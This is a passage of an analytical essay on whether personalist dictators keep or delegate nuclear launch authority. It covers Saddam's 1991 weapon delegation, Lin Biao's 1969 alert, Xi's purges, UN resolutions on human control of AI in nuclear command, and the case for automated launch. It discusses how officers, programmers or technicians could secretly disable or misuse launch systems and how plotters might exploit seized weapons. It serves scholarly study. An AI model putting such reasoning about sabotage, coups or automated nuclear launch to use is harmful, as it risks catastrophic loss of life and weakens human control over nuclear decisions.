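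In 1973, Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the government. The regime then created more security agencies and had them watch the army and one another. One agency, with 5,000 members, had enough agents for every level of the armed forces. A regime that handled nuclear weapons the same way would divide the parts among separate bodies, as India did, and have those bodies inform on each other. An officer trying to retaliate lawfully would need all of them to cooperate. If only the ruler had authority over all of them, nobody would have the authority to bring the parts together after his death.

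Talmadge expects regimes that fear coups to limit contact between military units, because officers who can talk freely about a battle can also plan a coup. She also expects officers to keep bad news from their superiors. In Syria, perhaps three or four security chiefs had the right to telephone Asad. A radar commander who thought he saw incoming missiles would have had to go through one of them. Under such rules, a missile crew that lost contact with the capital could not easily ask a neighbouring base whether a war had started, and a technician who found a faulty launcher might not report it.

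Command in these armies is also highly centralised. Field officers decide almost nothing, the ruler may direct important units himself, and he moves commanders often so that they don't form bonds with their troops. This resembles assertive control of nuclear weapons, applied to conventional forces. A missile commander who changed posts every year would have little chance to win over his crews or learn his equipment.

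Quinlivan calculated that a community needs more than 70,000 people to supply 10,000 young men for one division, even if every man of the right age serves. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1% of Iraq's population, so he had to recruit most of his army elsewhere. A nuclear force is far smaller. At the same ratio, a community of 3,500 could supply 500 guards and crewmen, so a ruler seeking loyalty could staff the whole force with people tied to him by family. He would be less likely to find enough missile engineers among them.

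Talmadge argues that rulers not only favour friends but also hold back officers who have proved themselves in battle, because such men could lead a coup. McMahon and Slantchev disagree. In their model, a ruler does better to hire the most competent general available and limit his resources, since an incompetent one wastes whatever he gets. To test this, they followed the 27 men besides Saddam who served in Iraq's high command in 1987 and 1988. By 1990 or 1991, 11 held the same posts, 8 had risen, 2 had retired and 2 were dead, and they could not trace the other 4. Saddam evidently did not get rid of successful generals as soon as the war with Iran ended. That he kept them tells us less about how much freedom he gave them, which is what matters for delegation.

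Talmadge expects rulers who fear coups to restrict exercises, ban live fire and keep units from training together, especially near the capital. Quinlivan thought that such rulers wanted technically skilled officers, because skilled officers understand how risky a coup is and make detailed plans that the security services can discover. Both could be right about a nuclear force. A ruler needs technicians who can maintain a warhead, but he can forbid the full rehearsal in which crews receive an order, assemble a weapon and prepare to fire. The crews would then carry out the whole procedure for the first time in a war.

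Together, these methods would make theft and mutiny much harder. They would do less to prevent accidents, and some would make accidents more likely, because the people handling the weapons would be poorly trained and afraid to report mistakes.

### What could a plotter do with a nuclear weapon?

Arceneaux argues that control of the weapons denies resources to rivals, but it is unclear what a rival would do with one. Quinlivan uses the strategist Edward Luttwak's definition of a coup, in which a small group takes over a critical part of the state and uses it to push the government out of the rest. The remaining officials then have to accept the new rulers quickly. Plotters can't occupy a ministry or a television station with a ballistic missile. Firing it at the capital would destroy the government they hope to run, and officers might not believe a threat to do so.

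The political scientist Naunihal Singh, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback*, argues that coups tend to succeed by controlling what people expect to happen, more than through superior firepower. Pakistan's 1999 coup is consistent with this. The country had tested nuclear weapons the year before, but the army could remove the prime minister without them. In Svolik's account, where nuclear weapons play no part, the prime minister's popularity had fallen and he lost a public confrontation when he tried to dismiss the army chief.

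A nuclear weapon might still help a plotter in other ways. Troops loyal to the ruler would hesitate to storm the base where he kept it, and foreign governments would want to talk to him. If the plotter announced that he held the arsenal, undecided officers might conclude that he had already won, so the weapon has some value under Singh's argument too.

A seized nuclear weapon would be more useful to rebels far from the capital than to plotters who must take the palace in a night. According to McLauchlin's research, as described in Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping, Part II*, personalist regimes are especially prone to revolts in which part of the army breaks away. A general at a remote missile base could hold out there and bargain for immunity or a share of power, much as soldiers in Svolik's account use the threat of intervention. Even a ruler who doubted that the general could get past the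 weapons' locks would have trouble attacking him.

Fear that a plotter will use a nuclear weapon to seize the capital is a weak reason for a ruler to keep personal control of the weapons. A ruler has more reason to worry about a breakaway general, or about plotters who would stage a conventional coup and expect to inherit the arsenal.

### Personalist rulers and the bomb

Many early studies compared democracies with all other states and found that regime type had little or no effect on which states sought nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, thought this comparison obscured important differences between dictatorships. They separated personalist regimes from the others, accounted for the timing of nuclear programmes, and found that personalist regimes were significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than any other type. They argue that this is because personalist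 rulers see the bomb as protection for their regimes and few people around them can stop them.

In a 2012 article, Weeks compared how readily different types of authoritarian government start international conflicts. She found personalist rulers more prone to conflict, a result that Inkstick also cites. She argues that these rulers answer to no powerful group at home, and that the way many of them rose to power makes them more inclined to use force.

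Neither study measures launch control. Way and Weeks examined whether states sought the bomb, and most personalist rulers who sought it never had launch authority to delegate because they never acquired a weapon. Weeks examined how conflicts begin, and a ruler can start one while keeping every nuclear decision to himself. Even Way and Weeks's explanation, that these rulers want the bomb to protect their regimes, could support either keeping or delegating launch authority, because such a ruler may fear a coup, a first strike or both.

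### Whether a personalist state can run a complex system

Rulers might also keep personal control because they are unable to delegate safely. Safe delegation depends on locks, codes and protected communications, which competent organisations must build and test, and personalist rulers often damage such organisations.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied the failed nuclear weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya using archives, fieldwork and interviews with scientists and officials. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she argues that both rulers had weakened state institutions to concentrate power, which left them unable to plan a complicated technical project or check its progress. Neither ruler understood nuclear science. Their scientists passed on selected information, often ran the programmes without interference, and did not always know what the ruler wanted.

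The damage was worse in Libya than in Iraq, because Gaddafi dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s. Saddam built a bloated state that his own officials found hard to navigate. Braut-Hegghammer recounts in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* that Saddam's son-in-law even broke Saddam's main rule for the nuclear programme by seeking sensitive help abroad.

The same problem of oversight is more dangerous in a command system. A ruler eventually learns that a bomb programme has failed, but a lock that doesn't hold, or a radio link that would fail in an attack, can go unnoticed for years if nobody dares to test it and report the result. Physical custody is easier to check. A ruler can count his warheads and put a relative in charge of the vault. Some rulers may keep tight control because they can't rely on anything more complicated.

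The evidence for this is suggestive, not conclusive. In a talk at the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, Braut-Hegghammer treated the fact that neither ruler made the bomb his top priority as the main reason for failure. Iraq also came close to succeeding. She expects state capacity to vary among personalist regimes, and North Korea's arsenal shows that such a regime can build nuclear weapons.

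### Would a secure ruler delegate?

A ruler who has already purged everyone likely to plot against him may have less to fear from his officers, and so be freer to delegate than a weak ruler. Talmadge's theory supports part of this, since she argues that regimes without serious coup fears can give field commanders real authority. Rulers can also loosen control when a foreign enemy becomes the greater danger. Stalin purged his officers before the Second World War but relaxed some of his controls as the threat from Germany grew, and Saddam did something similar during the war with Iran.

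The officers who remain after a purge may also have no safe way to change sides. Svolik suggests that Syria's Alawite officers, who came from the same religious minority as the Asads, fought so hard for the regime because they expected to fall with it. Quinlivan makes the same point about Iraq's secret police, whose crimes meant they could not defect. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 of these policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. People in that position would have less reason than Paine's competent officers to hold their fire after the ruler's death.

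However, the regimes that can delegate most safely tend not to be personalist. Talmadge mainly means single-party states with strong institutions. Meng and Paine's *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* finds a similar advantage in regimes that began as rebellions. Rebel leaders had to trust their commanders during the fighting and could credibly share power with them afterwards. A ruler who concentrates all power in himself gives up that security. Purges are a poor substitute, because they can't guarantee that the next officers will stay loyal. Using data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, *The Myth of Coup-proofing* concludes that the risk of a coup remains high even for rulers who last a long time.

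A secure ruler's position can change quickly, as Asad's did in Syria. By late 1983, he had ruled for thirteen years, and his brother Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus, four brigades assigned to protect the regime. Then Asad fell seriously ill. He suspected that Rifaat meant to replace him and brought other loyal units into the capital. The two sides faced off for weeks, until Asad met his brother in person and Rifaat backed down. Asad later reduced Rifaat's force to an ordinary army division, and Rifaat went into exile in Geneva. If Syria had had nuclear weapons, Rifaat would have been an obvious person to trust with them, and Asad's incapacity would have been an obvious condition for giving Rifaat launch authority.

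## Have personalist rulers ever let others launch?

In January 1991, Saddam Hussein prepared to let others launch. His missiles and bombs carried chemical and biological agents because Iraq had not yet built a nuclear weapon, but he still had to decide who could use them if an enemy killed him or cut him off. More evidence survives about his decision than about any other personalist ruler's. China had nuclear weapons under Mao Zedong and has far more under Xi Jinping, but outsiders know much less about who could fire them.

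### What Saddam ordered

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN Security Council gave it until 15 January 1991 to leave. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that Saddam Hussein made the major strategic decisions alone. It also found that his subordinates sometimes acted on what they took to be his unspoken wishes, which is alarming if they control missiles.

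His main long-range weapon was the al-Husayn, a Scud missile that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly 650 km. By early April 1990, two brigades armed with it had moved into the western desert, within range of Israel. Their commander, Hazim al-Ayyubi, was supposed to deter an Israeli attack while other forces took Kuwait, but nobody told him about the invasion beforehand.

In a later memoir that closely follows a journal from 1991, al-Ayyubi wrote that on 8 January he received instructions about "special weapons", the Iraqi army's term for chemical and biological munitions. His men had to be ready to use them as soon as an order came, or if Iraq suffered a massive strike. Four days later, Saddam told him to answer any attack with conventional warheads first. Saddam put a trusted bodyguard in charge of a system of code words, with its own radio and telephone network, for reaching the missile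 commander if that guidance changed.

At about the same time, a tape recorder captured Saddam discussing the weapons over a meal with senior officials. He said he wanted the warheads and bombs in the hands of the men who would use them. Husayn Kamil, the minister for military industry, replied that chemical warheads were already at the air bases, but that his own organisation still had the biological ones hidden underground at three sites far from Baghdad. He said moving them would take about a week. Saddam demanded to know why they were there and said he wanted everything ready by the 15th. He listed Riyadh, Jeddah and the cities of Israel as targets.

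Saddam then said that if he were gone and the men with the weapons did not hear his voice, they would hear somebody else's and could take the order from that person. Nobody on the recording says who that would be. Saddam also wanted to give the men a signed authorisation "in case something happens to me", along with sealed orders listing their targets. Having somebody else give the order amounts to naming a successor, while the signed authorisation is closer to pre-delegation. Saddam seems to have wanted both and did not explain how they would work together.

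### What would have released the weapons?

UN inspectors heard a different version four years later, in September 1995. *Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs in Iraq* (Duelfer, 2002) describes a meeting that Duelfer, then an inspector, held with Iraqi ministers and officials. Husayn Kamil had fled to Jordan the month before, and the regime had become unusually candid because it was worried about what he would reveal. The officials said that Iraq had filled missile warheads and bombs before the war, dispersed them, and given advance authority to use them if American forces moved on Baghdad.

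Saddam had mentioned another condition in December 1990, when he told young Jordanian visitors that Iraq would answer an Israeli atomic attack with chemical weapons. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has a transcript, *A Meeting of Saddam Hussein with Delegation of the Jordanian Arab Democratic* (1990).

| Evidence | What would have led to use | Who would have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Saddam to Jordanian visitors, December 1990 | An Israeli nuclear attack | Not stated |
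| Al-Ayyubi's account of his orders, January 1991 | An order, or a massive strike on Iraq | Saddam, or possibly al-Ayyubi |
| Recording of Saddam, January 1991 | "Great necessity", or Saddam's absence | Saddam, an unnamed substitute, or men with his written authority |
| Iraqi officials to Duelfer, September 1995 | An American advance on Baghdad | Commanders he had authorised in advance |

These accounts could all be true, since a ruler can set several conditions. But al-Ayyubi's is hard to take literally. On 17 January, coalition aircraft began a weeks-long bombing campaign that most people would call a massive strike. Al-Ayyubi's crews fired al-Husayn missiles at Israel, but the US Department of Defense later found no convincing evidence that any carried a chemical or biological warhead. Perhaps "massive" meant nuclear, or perhaps al-Ayyubi understood that he should wait for the code word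 whatever his instructions said. Another officer might have interpreted such a vague condition less cautiously.

A missile unit could also have lost contact with Baghdad while Saddam was still alive, so silence from the capital would have been a poor sign that he was dead. Iraq had restricted its forces' use of radio, which all but ensured that the first reports of the American attack never reached Baghdad.

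### How reliable is the evidence?

The officials who spoke in 1995 had reason to exaggerate, because they wanted to credit the weapons with saving the regime. They told Duelfer that dispersing the weapons and authorizing their use in advance had apparently kept the Americans out of Baghdad. But delegation can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and the inspectors got this account more than four years after the war. The weapons themselves are a more plausible deterrent, because American intelligence expected Iraq to use chemical weapons.

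The recording is better evidence, since Saddam was talking to his own officials and not to an enemy or an inspector. It also supports the main point of the 1995 account, that he meant others to be able to act without him. But it shows only that he said he would give a written authorisation, not that he signed one.

The recording is weaker evidence about the state of the weapons. Husayn Kamil told Saddam that the warheads were ready to launch at any time, but he may have been saying what Saddam wanted to hear. Earlier in the conversation, when Saddam complained about the collar of a new suit, Husayn Kamil assured him that he was absolutely right. The US Department of Defense concluded that problems with fuses and with stability in flight would have prevented an effective attack. Saddam may have delegated the use of the weapons without knowing that they barely worked.

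Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, reportedly told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its biological stocks in the autumn of 1990 because it feared a bomb would release them. That contradicts Husayn Kamil's statement in January that he still had them. The Iraq Survey Group accepted the later date. It found that organisations under Husayn Kamil had worked with the air force and the missile command to disperse the biological and chemical warheads before the war, and that the weapons allegedly stayed at the dispersal sites until July 1991.

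There is a separate dispute about why Saddam never used them. The Washington Institute, summarising a talk by the researcher David Palkki, lists three common explanations: he feared American nuclear retaliation, he feared that the United States would decide to overthrow him, or technical trouble and American air power prevented their use. Duelfer got the impression from the officials he met that Saddam had expected retaliation to end his regime and probably his life. These accounts address only why Saddam did not order their use. Nobody knows whether his officers would have acted without an order, because the Americans stopped well short of Baghdad and he survived.

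### Would he have done the same with nuclear weapons?

Iraq's arrangements resemble conditional delegation. A ministry under a member of the ruler's family held the most sensitive weapons until a few days before the war, when the ruler ordered them sent to the forces. Arceneaux's theory predicts conditional delegation for a nuclear-armed ruler who faces both a stronger invader and serious threats at home.

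However, Iraqi soldiers already knew chemical weapons, having used about 101,000 chemical munitions against Iran, so giving them out again was not new. There were also too many to keep in a palace vault or for a ruler to check each one himself. One defence ministry memorandum from the time lists 13,000 mustard-gas shells, 8,320 rockets filled with nerve agent and 1,232 bombs at a single complex, and moving them would have taken more than 120 trucks. The same memorandum mentions only 25 "special warheads", a number closer to the size of a new nuclear arsenal, and Saddam made his most elaborate arrangements for these.

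A rebellious officer could also have bargained far more effectively with a nuclear weapon than with a few mustard shells, so Saddam would have had more to fear from delegating control of nuclear weapons than of chemical ones. But keeping that control to himself would have made him a more tempting target.

Saddam's plan for Kuwait's oil suggests how he weighed such risks. His forces had prepared to blow up the country's oil installations, and most of the units involved on land needed his order to do it. The exception was al-Wafra, a field near the Saudi border, where the local commander could act whenever he saw danger. Naval officers had similar authority over the facilities they controlled. Saddam delegated the decision where his own order might come too late and where an officer who abused the power could burn some oil but not threaten him.

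Saddam's choice of custodian, his son-in-law Husayn Kamil, is less reassuring. Husayn Kamil had broken the nuclear programme's rules by seeking help abroad. He had married Saddam's favourite daughter, run the Special Security Organization and overseen the Republican Guard, and by 1990 he was very likely the second most powerful man in Iraq, according to the Iraq Survey Group. In August 1995, he defected to Jordan. He returned six months later, supposedly with a promise of a pardon, and members of his own family killed him. If Saddam had kept nuclear weapons during those years under the relative he trusted most, that relative would have defected and told foreigners where they were.

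### Lin Biao's alert order

China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, and in October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. By then, Mao had begun the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies inside the party and the state. Rival factions fought in the institutes that designed the weapons. The purges removed the first commander of the Second Artillery, the new missile force, within months of his appointment.

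Scholars generally think that China stored its warheads apart from its missiles and that the party leadership kept the power to decide on their use. Such assertive control may have suited Mao's suspicions, but a country can adopt it without a suspicious ruler, as India did. It is hard to establish how well the leadership controlled the warheads during the worst of the Cultural Revolution, because few Chinese records on the subject are open.

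In 1969, Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border, and Chinese leaders began to fear a nuclear attack. In a conversation recorded in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Mao told colleagues, including defence minister Lin Biao, that the north must prepare and that China would strike only after the enemy had struck. He wanted the nuclear bases to be ready for enemy bombing. A country that expects to be hit before it strikes has little need to let local commanders fire quickly.

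By October, the leaders had decided not to stay together in Beijing. Mao went to Wuhan and Lin to Suzhou, while the general staff moved into a nuclear shelter in the hills west of the capital. Lin then ordered 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 aircraft and 600 vessels to scatter from their bases, according to O'Neill's *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack*. Historians usually call this Order Number One. The alert included the Second Artillery, and it may be the only time China has put its nuclear missiles on full alert.

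Accounts differ on what Mao knew about the order. In the official Chinese version, Lin acted without permission and was rehearsing a seizure of power, and Mao was furious when he found out. But that version took shape after September 1971, when Lin died in a plane crash in Mongolia while fleeing China, and the party needed to explain why Mao's chosen successor had been a traitor. Some historians think that Lin was carrying out Mao's general wish to prepare for an attack, and that staff officers turned Lin's brief remarks into a formal order that sounded more dramatic than he intended. Lin's office may have told Mao about the order at around the time it went out.

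On either account, Lin could alert the missile force from several hundred kilometres away, but there is no good evidence that he could launch anything. China had only a few missiles, which burned liquid fuel and took hours to prepare. An alert would still have brought crews closer to being able to fire, whether or not anyone gave them permission.

The episode also shows that keeping a deputy away from the ruler is risky even if the ruler doesn't delegate launch authority. Separating Mao and Lin protected against losing both to a single Soviet strike, but it put Lin in another city, with a line to the armed forces, when they were most likely to obey an urgent order.

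### Xi's purges and a faster nuclear force

Xi Jinping has concentrated more power than any Chinese leader since Mao. He ended the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. China still has a large and functioning party, so scholars can disagree about whether his rule is fully personalist. The question is less important in nuclear matters because he chairs the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the nuclear forces.

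Xi has repeatedly removed the people who would carry out his orders. In 2023, he replaced the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, as the Second Artillery is now called, with men from the navy and the air force. In October 2025, the party announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including the new Rocket Force commander and one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the head of the joint staff. That left only Xi and one other member in good standing, out of the seven who started the commission's term in 2022.

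Putting outsiders in charge of a force is a familiar coup-proofing measure. But the authorities accused many of these officers of corruption, and the charge may be true. American officials reportedly believed in early 2024 that some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel and that some silo lids did not open properly. A leader who discovered that would have good reason to dismiss those responsible even if he did not fear a coup.

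Over the same years, China has been preparing to launch faster. It has built more than 300 missile silos and is adding satellites and radars that can detect an attack. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards what Chinese officers call an "early warning counterstrike" and Western strategists call launch on warning. China would fire after its sensors had detected incoming missiles but before they landed. Beijing maintains that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and launching on warning would not break that promise as long as the warning were correct.

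A suspicious ruler's wish to limit who can launch conflicts with the need for speed. Such a ruler wants to keep warheads locked away, but a missile that must leave its silo within minutes can't wait for a warhead to arrive from a store in the mountains. Launch on warning therefore puts complete weapons in the hands of crews in peacetime.

Launching on warning conflicts much less with a ruler's control over launch authority. A ruler who can launch before the enemy's missiles land is still alive to give the order himself, so he has less need to authorise anyone else to act after his death. Good early warning and fast communications could therefore suit Xi's distrust of his generals. The Soviet Union and the United States both built such systems during the Cold War, and Xi could add electronic locks that only the central leadership can open.

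Short warning times limit Xi's ability to make the launch decision himself. If a missile from the United States takes 30 minutes to arrive, the Chinese system needs 5 minutes to detect and confirm it, and sending the order and firing take another 5, at most 20 minutes remain to find Xi, brief him and get a decision. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes 12 minutes, at most 2 remain. With so little time, he would have to accept the risk of losing his silos, authorise someone else in advance, or let a machine take over part of the process.

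Purges make it harder to use the remaining minutes well. The officers who interpret the warning may be new to their posts, and they have seen what happened to their predecessors. They might hesitate to tell Xi that an alarm is probably false, or even to wake him. Xi does not have to act on a doubtful warning, because China can still rely on its mobile missiles and submarines to retaliate later. China has not disclosed how he has arranged launch authority between himself and the commission, or who would inherit it if he died.

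### A short and lopsided record

Iraq, Mao's China and Xi's China are too few cases to establish how personalist rulers usually behave. Only Iraq had clear plans to let others launch, and the weapons were not nuclear.

The surviving evidence may also be unrepresentative. Historians can listen to Saddam's recordings because the United States overthrew him and captured them. A ruler who delegated nuclear launch and stayed in power would still be keeping his secrets. The best evidence therefore comes from a regime that was about to fight a far stronger enemy, when delegation was most tempting, and historians can infer little from it about what such a ruler does in an ordinary year.

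No personalist ruler is known to have adopted automated launch. Saddam is a partial test of whether one would. He worried about his own death and could have obtained timers and sensors, but he relied on a bodyguard with a radio. However, he had only weeks to prepare, and his missiles needed crews to fuel and raise them, so a machine could at most have sent those crews the order to fire. Rulers with solid-fuel missiles, which can stand ready in silos for years, could automate the launch itself.

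### Have these governments promised to keep humans in control?

On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping of China and President Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" as militaries develop artificial intelligence. The statement does not provide for inspections or define human control. A ruler who set the conditions for a launch months in advance could argue that a human had already made the decision.

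A year later, the UN General Assembly tried to go further with *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that systems that use AI will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It takes note of the US-Chinese affirmation and a similar one by Britain and France, and calls for others. It mentions no such declaration by Russia or North Korea.

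The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from a research school in Singapore, summarises the reasons that governments gave:

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other recognised nuclear powers |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first |
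| North Korea | Against | None reported |
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out other nuclear risks from AI and differences between states' practices |

Russia's and North Korea's votes are not a sign that they plan to automate launch, since three democracies voted the same way despite having already endorsed human control in the statements that the resolution cites. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to wider hostility towards international rules on AI.

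North Korea also opposed a milder resolution on military AI, which mainly arranged informal talks in Geneva and passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Russia, Israel, the United States and Burundi also voted against it. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so its voting record is slightly more favourable to international discussion than the American one, although it has not accepted any binding limit.

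The focus on AI could also miss the simplest kind of automated launch, a device that fires missiles under a preset rule. RSIS uses "AI" only for machine learning, which excludes such a device. The resolution demands human control over every nuclear command system, including this kind, but it asks governments to publish policies only for systems that include AI. A government could publish and follow such a policy and still have a machine that launches missiles without anyone's consent.

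## Would a ruler trust a machine more than an officer?

Officers who hold a dictator's nuclear weapons can fail him in two opposite ways. They might misuse the weapons while he is alive, by firing them without his order or using them to bargain against him, or they might refuse to fire them once he is dead.

Officers can have good reasons to disobey a launch order. Suppose an enemy has just killed the ruler and his closest aides, and the commander of a missile brigade has standing orders to retaliate. The ruler can no longer reward or punish him. If he fires, the enemy will probably destroy his base and much of the country, perhaps including his family. If he does nothing, the enemy may offer a ceasefire, and he may have a future as a general under the next government. An enemy who expects him to do nothing has less reason to avoid killing the ruler.

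Personal control nearly rules out misuse by officers, but nobody can fire after the ruler's death, which benefits the enemy as much as officers refusing to fire would. Giving officers the ability to launch makes retaliation possible but not certain, and they could misuse that ability at any point while the ruler is in power.

A machine addresses the risk that an officer would refuse to launch in order to protect his career or family. The risk of misuse is lower than if officers held the codes, since with a machine they don't need any while the ruler is alive, but higher than if everything were kept in a vault, because the weapons have to be ready to fire. A ruler who fears only a coup would therefore do better with the vault. The machine should appeal to one who also expects an enemy to try to kill him and doubts that his officers would retaliate.

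### The case for automation

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggest in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a small number of trusted agents could keep control, and that this might be especially attractive to a regime that feared a coup or interference by its military elite.

They make the suggestion briefly, while discussing uncrewed launch vehicles such as nuclear-armed drones. A drone replaces the crew and leaves the decision with the ruler. Fewer people handle a ready weapon, and no pilot can turn back. Uncrewed aircraft can also stay in the air longer, so they are less likely to be destroyed on the ground. B-2 bomber crews have flown for 40 hours at most, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. But if the ruler dies, nobody is left to order the drone to attack. For it to attack anyway, he would have to program it in advance,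 which would automate the decision as well.

Horowitz and colleagues also expect a country's interest in automation to depend on how safe from attack it thinks its weapons are. A country that is sure it could retaliate after a first strike gains little from a more automatic launch and has good reason to avoid accidents. A country that expects to lose its command system in the first hour may accept more risk. A dictator with a small arsenal, whose bunker the enemy has already found, has about as much reason as anyone to accept that risk. Machines also do routine tasks more precisely than people, without getting tired or distracted, and automation has helped make air travel safer.

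A machine might also make the ruler's threat more believable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points out that a nuclear-armed enemy may not believe a nuclear threat, because carrying it out would usually be suicidal. A computer does not take that into account unless somebody programs it to. The published version of the study, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal." An enemy deciding whether to kill the ruler could no longer count on the ruler's officers holding back to save their own lives.

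Very few scholars recommend automated launch for any country. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin came close in 2019, when they argued that the United States might need an automated response system because new weapons were cutting the time to react. Even people who want much more AI in nuclear command usually exclude the launch decision. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, one speaker defended using AI across almost the entire system, but not for releasing weapons without human oversight.

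In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department, insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. Once they have been launched, he expects leaders to delegate many decisions to AI, possibly including some launches. That might include a device that fires only after a nuclear explosion on the ruler's territory, but one that fires when conventional missiles kill the ruler would leave the first decision to a machine.

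### The people behind the machine

People still have to design the machine, connect it to sensors and keep it working. Any of them could betray the ruler.

The programmers turn the ruler's launch conditions into code that he almost certainly can't read. One of them could add a hidden command that blocks a launch and sell it to a plotter or a foreign intelligence service. The ruler could have a rival team inspect the code, much as dictators set security agencies to watch one another, but then twice as many people would know how to defeat the system. He might be tempted to imprison the programmers when they finish, which would leave nobody to repair it.

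The technicians who maintain the sensors can prevent retaliation by disabling them. Suppose a technician doesn't want his children to die in a nuclear war, so he disconnects the detector he is responsible for and reports that it works. An officer who refuses to fire has to disobey an order, perhaps in front of armed colleagues, but the technician acts in secret years in advance, and the ruler never finds out. Ordinary faults may also go unreported, because people in such regimes often hide bad news.

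Maintenance crews have the best opportunity to misuse the weapons because they visit missiles that are ready to fire, and some of them have to open the device that holds the codes. A general who wanted to seize the arsenal would therefore try to recruit them first.

Still, a ruler may find these specialists easier to control than a missile force. He might need to trust a few dozen of them instead of several hundred officers, and he can afford to pay and watch so small a group closely. He can also install spare detectors. If the system has twenty detectors and needs signals from any five, sixteen technicians would have to disable theirs before it failed. But spare detectors also make a false launch more likely, because faulty signals from any five would be enough to cause one.

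Outsiders could also disable the machine. A ruler who expects an American attack would have to ask whether the United States could switch it off beforehand. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 operation against Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. Keeping the machine off every network would help but might not be enough, since Stuxnet reached an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

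A complicated machine would also depend on the information the ruler's subordinates gave it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate whether the United States was gaining the ability to win a nuclear war. Horowitz and colleagues write that intelligence officers tended to report what matched their leaders' suspicions, so the program's results made those leaders more suspicious. Officers who feared a personalist ruler would have even more reason to report what he expected. A flash detector avoids this problem, which is one reason to prefer a simple trigger.

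It is hard to predict how much a ruler would trust the machine. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after either made a mistake. If this holds for dictators, one false alarm in a test could end the project. But other research finds that people who are used to a reliable system stop questioning it, which is called automation bias. A ruler whose technicians hid every fault would never see the machine fail, and he could come to trust it far too much.

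### Losing the power to wait

A ruler who controls the launch himself can delay it for an hour while he calls the enemy's leader or waits for a second report. He can also accept the loss of one city without retaliating, to try to save the others.

Suppose a nuclear missile lands outside the ruler's capital during a border war. He survives in a bunker and wants to offer a truce, but the explosion has destroyed his communications. The machine has detected the explosion and lost his signal, so it fires two hours later, and the enemy responds with its whole arsenal. A human commander might have sent a driver to look for him before firing.

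Horowitz and colleagues describe the general problem as tight coupling, in which one event leads straight to the next with little time for anyone to step in. They also warn that automated systems are brittle, meaning they work well in conditions their designers expected but can fail badly in others. In 2007, a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications when they crossed the international date line. The designers of a retaliation system would have even less experience to learn from. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there are no data from nuclear wars to train a machine on. A simple rule needs no training, but its designers still have to guess how an attack will register on their sensors.

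A false launch would be a disaster for everyone, and the ruler would lose what he built the machine to protect. It could happen without a software fault. If one of his own warheads exploded by accident near the capital, the detectors would correctly register a nuclear explosion, and the blast might also cut his communications.

Schwartz and Horowitz think that political leaders may be reluctant to build automated nuclear launch systems because they fear escalation and the loss of personal control. That seems especially plausible for a ruler whose power depends on deciding everything himself. But a device that acts only after his death would reduce his control during his lifetime only if it wrongly registered him as dead. Loss of control is a much stronger objection to a machine that can overrule a living leader.

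AI Frontiers objects more broadly that AI will never be in a position to decide to use nuclear weapons, since that will always be a decision of politics and war. That objection doesn't rule out automated launch, because setting a machine to avenge him would itself be the ruler's political decision.

The machine could also deter a coup. If losing contact with the ruler were enough to trigger it, plotters who killed or arrested him might start a nuclear war within hours. But a stroke might also trigger it and destroy his country. If the machine also had to detect a nuclear explosion before launching, a stroke wouldn't trigger it, but neither would a coup, so it would no longer deter plotters.

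### Could he switch it on only in a crisis?

A ruler could, however, keep his warheads in storage in ordinary years and switch the machine on only when war seemed close. According to Horowitz and colleagues, former Soviet officers said that Perimeter, the Soviet semi-automatic system, was meant to be used this way. There would be far fewer days on which a false alarm could cause a launch, and the ruler would keep personal control for most of his time in office.

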